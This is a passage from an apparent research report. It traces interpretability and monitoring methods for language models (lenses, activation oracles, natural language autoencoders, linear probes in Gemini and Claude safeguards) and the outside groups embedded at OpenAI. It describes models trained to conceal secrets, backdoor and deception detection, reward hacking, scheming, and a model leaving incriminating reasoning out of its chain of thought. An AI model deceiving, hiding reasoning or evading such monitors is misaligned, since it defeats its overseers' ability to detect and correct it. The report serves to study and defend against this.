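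In an invented example, the direction for "city" is (0, 2) and the direction for "Paris" is (2, 0). Halfway through the model, the activation is (0.5, 1.5), which gives "city" a score of 3 and "Paris" a score of 1. At the last layer, the activation is (2, 0.5), which gives "city" a score of 1 and "Paris" a score of 4. The lens shows that the prediction changed from "city" to "Paris" in the second half of the model.

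In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example with GPT-Neo, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. They argue that even where the lens seems to work, a feature may have a different direction in an early layer than in the last one. To make their tuned lens, they train a small correction for each layer that converts the activation into the form needed for the final comparison, without changing the model itself. They tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more reliable than the logit lens.

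Both lenses appear to have come from outside the frontier labs, though one author is pseudonymous, so this is hard to confirm. The nonprofits EleutherAI and FAR AI list the tuned lens paper on their sites, and one of its authors, Logan Smith, later worked on SAEs in Cunningham's group. Both lenses produce only a ranking of tokens, so they may show that a model is about to write "Paris" but can't express a thought such as "the user is probably a child".

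### Asking the model about its own activation

Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, get longer descriptions by giving the activation back to a language model. The researcher runs the model on some text, saves an activation, and writes a second prompt that asks for a description of a placeholder word. The researcher then replaces the placeholder's vector with the saved activation, and the model answers the prompt. This is the same operation as activation patching, except that the second prompt is a question about the activation instead of a near-copy of the first text.

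Haozhe Chen, Carl Vondrick and Chengzhi Mao developed SelfIE at Columbia University. Patchscopes came from Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, so it isn't clearly work from outside the frontier labs. Neither method needs training, but ordinary models aren't trained to read activations in place of words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested Patchscopes on seven yes-or-no tasks, and it did little better than guessing. They thought this was probably due more to sensitivity to the prompt's wording than to a basic inability.

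Alexander Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, added the training in 2024 for a task they called LatentQA. They needed activations whose contents they already knew, so they generated conversations in which a hidden instruction told the assistant to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. They could then take the correct answers to questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" from the instruction. They trained a copy of the model to answer these questions from the activations.

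Other groups trained similar models for narrow jobs, such as describing SAE features or what a chatbot assumes about its user.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen's team wanted one model that could answer any question about any activation. They called it an activation oracle. The oracle receives a prompt with one or more placeholders, followed by a question. After the second layer, the researchers add an activation to each placeholder's vector, scaled to the same length as that vector:

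new vector = p + ‖p‖ · a / ‖a‖

Here p is the placeholder's vector and a is the activation. If p is (3, 4), which has length 5, and a is (0, 20), then scaling a to length 5 gives (0, 5), and adding that to p gives the new vector (3, 9). Because of the scaling, one oracle can accept activations of very different sizes, as well as differences between two activations.

The team trained the oracles on about 1 million examples. Some were Pan's questions about hidden instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets. For the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. This last task needs no human labels, so any text can supply more data. Training took about 10 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B and 90 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

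They tested the oracles on copies of the models fine-tuned to hide something. Each of 20 such copies gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, where the models followed encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle's accuracy was 59% against 52%. On three of four such tasks, the best oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, including methods that used only the model's text output.

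One possible flaw in these results is text inversion, in which an oracle uses an activation to guess the surrounding text and then answers from the guess. An auditor would then learn nothing beyond what the transcript already contains. To test for this, the team fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. Asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the untrained models. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. So the oracles can read some information that is not in the text, but not much.

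Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that the oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express doubt. Other researchers soon found this to be a serious problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to check and confidently made things up when pressed for specifics. Text inversion explained many of the apparent successes. The researchers did this work in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, under Nanda and Rajamanoharan, according to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces some of the faults to Pan's dataset and the token-prediction task, and partly fixes them with better conversations and activations from several layers.

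The activation oracle paper was joint work between outside researchers and Anthropic. Karvonen led it as a MATS fellow. The paper also lists him at the nonprofit Truthful AI, along with James Chua and Owain Evans, and lists the other outside authors at EPFL, ENS Paris-Saclay, Northeastern University and MATS. The four Anthropic authors were Kit Fraser-Taliente, Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong, who ran the experiments on Claude, and Marks, who supervised the project with Evans.

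### How a natural language autoencoder works

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody has a dataset of correct descriptions of activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that doesn't need one. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into text and then back into an activation. If the second activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information.

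The NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's vector, and it writes an explanation of at most about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor reads only that explanation. It contains the original model's layers up to the one that the activation came from (usually about two-thirds of the way through), and it converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. If h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is the estimate, then training reduces

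loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄, and that the loss is 0.15. The variance explained is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

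Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because a copy has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when it gets one. So the team first gives both models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five things that would most help a language model predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the variance explained is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

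In the main stage of training, no more summaries are needed. Each step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several explanations of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor estimate the activation from each explanation, and measure the error.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write explanations with low errors, and adjust the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to the true activations.

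If four explanations of one activation have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the explanation with an error of 0.1 and less likely to write the one with an error of 0.3. Reinforcement learning is necessary because the verbalizer picks one word at a time, and gradients can't pass through that choice. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression.

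The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached a variance explained of 0.6 to 0.8. The score rose roughly logarithmically with the number of training steps, so each further gain requires many more steps than the last.

### Whether the explanations are readable and true

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled even as the score rose. The two models could also have developed a hidden code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Writing quality still declined steadily during training.

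False details are a bigger problem. The verbalizer described a text about Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty, which the text didn't mention. The team had another model check such claims against the source text and found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

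These checks only cover claims about the text the model was reading. An auditor usually cares more about claims about what the model was thinking, such as that it suspected a test, and there is no text to compare those with. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might also infer something that the activation doesn't contain.

The team tried to address this by changing explanations and observing the effect on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 finished a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the explanation of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two activations as a steering vector. Steering often made Claude end the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but it worked only about half the time.

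That vector might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a better test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Claude give more odd answers, although the edit didn't name any number. This is good evidence that the explanation reflected something the model was using. But the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

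NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the open model Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours, compared with 90 GPU-hours for the activation oracle on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens to write, so it is impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### A renamed tool and its origins

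Anthropic first used its verbalizer, then called an "activation oracle", in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 (system card, February 2026). Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company renamed the tool "activation verbalizer" to distinguish its unsupervised training from the supervised approach of Karvonen's team, which the card cites. In both audits, the tool's explanations suggested that Claude sometimes had information about its situation that it did not write down.

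The renaming shows that Anthropic saw the two tools as closely related. The three Anthropic researchers who had run the Claude experiments for the oracle paper also became the joint first authors of the NLA paper, and Marks worked on both. But the central idea of training on reconstruction came from Fraser-Taliente, not from the oracle paper. The NLA paper credits him with the original method, which he invented as a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme. He was already listed under Anthropic in the oracle paper of December 2025, so he may have had the idea before that paper came out.

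The NLA paper lists all its authors under Anthropic, but its acknowledgements mention an older proposal. In 2023 Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, independently wrote up a similar design, which they called a Consistency Lens. Roger later advised the NLA project.

On this report's scale, the evidence that outside work influenced the verbalizer is moderate. A joint methods paper connects Anthropic's team to outsiders who were training models to read activations, but no document describes what the company took from them. The evidence of influence is strong for Pan's LatentQA dataset, though only in research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to turn their Opus 4.6 verbalizer into an oracle that answers questions. The oracle did better than a copy of Claude with no earlier training in reading activations, but copies pretrained on simple token prediction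 were often as good and cost less to train.

According to the NLA paper, Slava Chalnev independently arrived at almost the same design. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, he describes training a decoder that turns activations from Qwen3-8B into text and an encoder that turns the text back into activations. He too used a supervised warm-up, followed by reinforcement learning with reconstruction as the reward. He took the decoder's architecture from Karvonen's oracles, so the oracle paper contributed directly to at least one of the two designs. Anthropic's team learned of his work while preparing their own paper. His post doesn't name an employer, so his status as an outsider is unconfirmed.

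Chalnev was more sceptical of the results than Anthropic. His decoder often got the structure of a text right but the contents wrong, as when it described a word problem about Alice giving away apples as one about Sarah giving away marbles. When he generated descriptions of 1,000 activations and reconstructed each activation from its description, the closest match was the correct activation 95.7% of the time. But he wrote that this mostly confirmed that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. A linear probe beat the decoder on all six of his classification tasks. A probe could also read the first digit of two-digit arithmetic answers from the activation every time, while the description contained that digit 52% of the time.

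His system was much smaller than Anthropic's, with 128 tokens per description and an 8-billion-parameter model, so these scores may understate what the method can do. The underlying problem is the same at any scale, because training rewards any text that helps the encoder, including a good guess at the original prompt.

### What outsiders have done with the released models

Along with the paper, Anthropic released its training code and NLAs trained for several open-weight models, and anyone can try these NLAs on Neuronpedia. According to a comment in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the open-weight models are Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Outsiders can't run the NLAs for Claude because that requires access to Claude's activations.

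Training a new NLA for every version of a model would be too expensive, so it matters whether an NLA trained on the original also works on fine-tuned versions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with 12 fine-tuned copies, each trained to conceal one of three words. Without further training, the verbalizers stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. This revealed the hidden word for most of their models, and further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results. All six authors were at the University of Southern Denmark.

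Others question whether a good reconstruction shows that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a false account of what the activation does. They compare this to how people often give inaccurate explanations of their own behaviour. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's 95.7% as the earliest evidence of this gap between identifying an activation and explaining it.

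The argument has some experimental support from people connected with Anthropic. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks that resemble an audit. Marco Bazzani was an Anthropic fellow, and Dan Mossing, who co-wrote the original NLA paper, works at the company. In one test, Qwen had to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was or what an essay writer's native language was. It was usually more accurate when reading NLA explanations of a few activations than when reading the text itself, so the explanations contained information the model had encoded but could not report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add.

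To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model judge the explanations and reward verifiably true statements. Doing this for the last 50 training steps improved accuracy, but doing it throughout training made the explanations vague. They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, which helped it find information that is clearest in the model's early layers.

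Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing saw the same on all their tests for the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell on the book-dating test and on a test for the method behind a maths answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a verbalizer with limited space may drop information an auditor would want in favour of details that help more in reconstructing the activation.

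## Linear probes as monitors

An activation verbalizer writes a description, while a linear probe outputs a single number that answers a question researchers chose beforehand. Researchers can count how often the probe is wrong, and running it takes almost no compute. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now all use classifiers in their products that take model activations as input.

### One score and a threshold

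A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

The sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

In an invented example, each activation has three numbers, the probe's weights are (1, −2, 0.5) and its constant is −0.5. A request for help breaking into a server has the activation (2.0, 0.1, 1.0), so its score is 2.0 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. A gardening question has the activation (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), so its score is −1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first.

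Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learns the weights from examples that someone has labelled harmful or harmless. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability for the harmful examples and lower it for the others, without changing the language model.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the AUC that Kantamneni's team used to compare plain probes with SAE probes. Suppose a probe gives three harmful examples scores of 1.8, 0.9 and −0.2, and three harmless ones scores of 0.3, −1.0 and −1.5. The harmful example scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of a harmful and a harmless example, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

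AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but a poor guide to how well one will work in a product. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its AUROC could be above 0.99, but it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A company couldn't block conversations on that basis, but it could send the flagged 1% to a slower, more accurate check.

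### From measuring instrument to safety tool

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, at the University of Montreal, introduced linear probes in 2016 to study image classifiers. They trained a probe on each layer and found that the image categories became easier to separate in later layers. They used the probes to learn about the network rather than to monitor it.

In 2024, Anthropic built a linear probe, a simple classifier, that detected the trigger in its backdoored insecure-code model. The team, led by Monte MacDiarmid, who had co-written the activation addition paper, did not need examples of the bad behaviour. They made the probe's direction by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe had an AUROC above 0.99. But Anthropic had planted the backdoors itself, and deception that arises by accident in training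 may look different inside a model.

In 2025, Apollo Research tested probes on less artificial forms of deception, using the open model Llama 3.3 70B. It trained the probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on scenarios in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Apollo still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

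In 2025, Alex McKenzie and colleagues, also outside the labs, used probes to detect high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to significant harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with around a millionth of the compute. The researchers suggested using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a monitor that uses more compute. Anthropic published its own study of low-compute probe filters the same year, so the two groups may have reached the design separately. Putting a low-compute filter before a more demanding one is a much older idea.

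### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because harmful requests can look like ordinary security work. The team trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on different kinds of data, including coding prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

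A probe scores the model's activation at every token, so it needs a rule for combining the scores. The usual rule is to average them. If 990 tokens score −1 and ten tokens score 8, the average is −0.91, and the probe misses the ten high-scoring tokens. Taking the highest score from any short stretch solves this problem, but a very long harmless prompt has many chances to produce one high score.

The results show both problems. The last column is an average over all the test sets, weighted so that a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

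| Classifier | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Long harmful prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 0.5% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Probe the team selected | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
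| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give the most weight. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average, so it is not linear. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave a slightly lower error but increased the training cost 22 times.

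The selected probe's errors also depended on the kind of prompt. It missed 26% of harmful multi-turn conversations, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that a variant of this probe outperformed all the language models, but their main table gives the variant an error of 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro. The error bars are wide, so "comparable", which they use elsewhere, is a better description.

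The stronger argument for probes is their cost, which Kramár and colleagues put at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. They also combined the two, relying on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sending the rest of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini produced a lower error than either method alone, though again with wide error bars.

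The team reports that these findings informed Google's deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from the team's test sets, so they don't show how often the deployed probes are wrong.

### Probes for Claude

Anthropic had previously protected Claude with separate language models that checked its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper on that system, reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and that Claude refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations.

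Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put a linear probe in front of a single separate classifier. The probe looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads activations from every layer while Claude writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

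final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65, so the probe's high score still raises the result when the classifier's score is low.

Such a probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge every token as it appears. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that beginning a low score. The team therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and gave each position a weight proportional to e^score. If three positions score −2, −1 and 3, the last receives about 98% of the weight, so the harmless beginning hardly affects training. Each change reduced how many harmful answers the probe missed, and combining them worked best.

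Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

On recorded attempts to get weapons information, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier when the team set both to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than a second language model's scores did, which helps explain why combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone.

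The team measured the full system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means a system scores traffic without affecting users, although the team also writes that the system guards that model. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system flagged about 50 for refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much computing power as Anthropic's single classifier that checked every exchange, and an eighth as much as a two-stage system without a probe.

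Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their table gives 0.073% for the previous generation of classifiers and 0.036% for the two-stage system without a probe. On those figures, the probe's main benefit was reducing compute, and refusals rose slightly when Anthropic added it.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers and refusal probes

OpenAI introduced what it calls activation classifiers with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and kept them for GPT-6 Astra, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI retrains the classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. It does not specify whether the classifiers are linear, and it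 reports the performance of the whole monitoring system rather than of the classifiers alone.

OpenAI also used probes to identify refusals in Astra's biology tests, and counted those refusals as correct answers. A model may know the answer to a question it refuses, so a raw score can underestimate its ability, while OpenAI's method gives an upper estimate.

| Biology test | OpenAI's threshold | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
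|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment raised the tacit knowledge score from below the threshold to above it, a difference equivalent to 16 of the test's 60 questions. Astra had already passed two other tests without the adjustment, and the probes probably didn't determine OpenAI's precautionary classification of it as "High" risk in biology.

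If a probe misclassifies a wrong answer as a refusal, the adjusted score is too high, which is the safer error for an upper estimate. If it misses a refusal, the score is too low. OpenAI does not report how often either error happened. It also doesn't describe the probes, so they may not be linear classifiers on activations.

### Who gets the credit

Kramár and colleagues at Google give the most detailed credit, attributing linear probes to Alain and Bengio, attention probes to Kantamneni's team, and the method of taking the highest average over a window to McKenzie's team. The probe Google selected combines the last two methods. This is strong evidence that Google adopted others' methods, and unlike in most of the earlier cases, the work fed into a product.

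The attention probe has a mixed origin, because Nanda was an author of both Kantamneni's paper and the Gemini one. Joshua Engels, who worked with Kantamneni on the MIT-led study, had also joined Google DeepMind by 2026. So had Bilal Chughtai, a co-author of Apollo's deception study, although his listed contributions to the Gemini paper were feedback and test infrastructure. McKenzie's averaging method is the clearest outside contribution.

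Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic cite Alain and Bengio for linear probes. They describe their weighting method as closely related to McKenzie's and explain how it differs, but they don't say they took it from McKenzie. This is strong evidence that the basic probe came from outside Anthropic, but weak evidence that the weighting method did. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the work on probe methods, had led one of the outside SAE groups in 2023. His move to Anthropic is better evidence of how SAE expertise reached the company than of how probes did.

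OpenAI cites no outside work in its description of Astra's activation classifiers. Its researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, had called linear probing "the baseline approach", which suggests that they regarded it as common knowledge. Treating it that way is fair for a method so close to textbook logistic regression, but it makes outside influence hard to trace.

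The published evidence suggests that probes have gone further into the labs' products than sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs or activation verbalizers. A filter doesn't have to explain anything, so a score is enough if it takes little compute and has a known error rate. But "old and simple" describes Anthropic's probe better than Google's, because ordinary linear probes had more than twice the error of the selected probe on Gemini.

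The production systems for Gemini and Claude look for misuse by users, while Anthropic's 2024 study and Apollo's looked for bad behaviour by the model. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour with a different system, which reads the model's actions, conversations and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, so a deception probe could be useful. To know how often such a probe was wrong, OpenAI would need reliably labelled examples of Astra deceiving someone, which are much harder to collect than examples of harmful requests.

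## Companies, nonprofits and fellowships between the labs and outside researchers

Goodfire, a startup outside the frontier labs, published *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating on the task. Two months later, Goodfire agreed to send its researchers into OpenAI to examine models during training.

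Several organisations now work between the labs and independent researchers. They build or host interpretability tools or test the labs' models, and some take money from a lab. People also carry methods between the labs and outside researchers through mentoring programmes and jobs.

### Goodfire

Goodfire, founded by Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam, raised $7 million in 2024. McGrath had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to the company's announcement, which 01net reprinted as *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box*.

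Anthropic invested in the next round, which raised $50 million in April 2025. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Anthropic put in $1 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology publication The Information. That was 2% of the round, so it probably gave Anthropic little control.

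In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* doesn't name Anthropic among the investors in this round, although its list ends with "and others".

Goodfire's first platform, Ember, let customers read and change a model's internal representations. By September 2026 the company was advertising Silico, with versions for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision. Its partners include the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft. Goodfire also reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations by using interpretability during training, and that it found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease inside a biological model. These claims come from a fundraising announcement, and none concerns a model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

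OpenAI became interested in Goodfire in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with the startup several times. The two companies didn't agree on a sale. According to IT之家, Goodfire's management thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

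The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire. In October 2026 Cammarata published an essay arguing that neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers believe. One of his examples was a neuron in an image model that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata argued that the neuron detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

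Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* compares Cammarata's new results with his earlier work at OpenAI. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. But the 2023 figure counted neurons whose written explanations captured most of their activity, a stricter standard than having one main meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, made a similar objection to comparing the old figure with Cammarata's estimate of roughly 90% for a newer open model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that researchers could ever be sure they had the complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might also play a part in a harmful plan when it is active together with another neuron.

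In November, OpenAI announced an agreement that brings Goodfire's researchers on site. They will use the company's own platform to monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work.

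OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire may well be contract work, but news coverage of it doesn't mention a fee, and no frontier lab has publicly confirmed buying a Goodfire product. The agreement could become strong evidence of uptake, because OpenAI itself named Goodfire and described the planned use of Goodfire's platform on OpenAI's models. It isn't strong evidence yet, because neither company has reported results from the platform.

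### Apollo Research and Transluce

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Goodfire, Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do. Only Goodfire's announced work focuses on the models' internals.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. They will also check whether training encouraged this behavior and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo previously worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers.

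Apollo's earlier interpretability work included end-to-end SAEs, which Google used in Gemma Scope 2, and probes for deception. OpenAI's description of Apollo's access covers models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, but doesn't mention activations. Apollo could use its probes on the checkpoints if OpenAI allowed it, but the description doesn't show that OpenAI will.

Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to see how well they detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. The review isn't evidence that OpenAI uses Docent or any interpretability tool from Transluce.

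Critics doubt that the assessors will be independent enough. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak with and can withhold information on grounds such as security or intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

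OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for such assessments yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo also negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work, so readers may at least learn where the gaps are. OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

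### Neuronpedia, EleutherAI and NDIF

Much of this field's work can be viewed on Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site for volunteers to write explanations of neurons. He then turned it into a platform for SAE researchers with a year of funding from the Long Term Future Fund, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*. Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote SAELens, supported the project.

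Each feature on the site has a page listing the texts that activate it most. Visitors can test a feature on new text, steer a model with it, or request the same data through an API, which lets other programs use the site. In June 2025, Lin reported a record 100,000 API calls in one day.

The money comes mostly from grants. Neuronpedia lists supporters including Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, says in Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* that he suggested Decode apply for a grant to generate feature pages and expected to pay for at least part of it.

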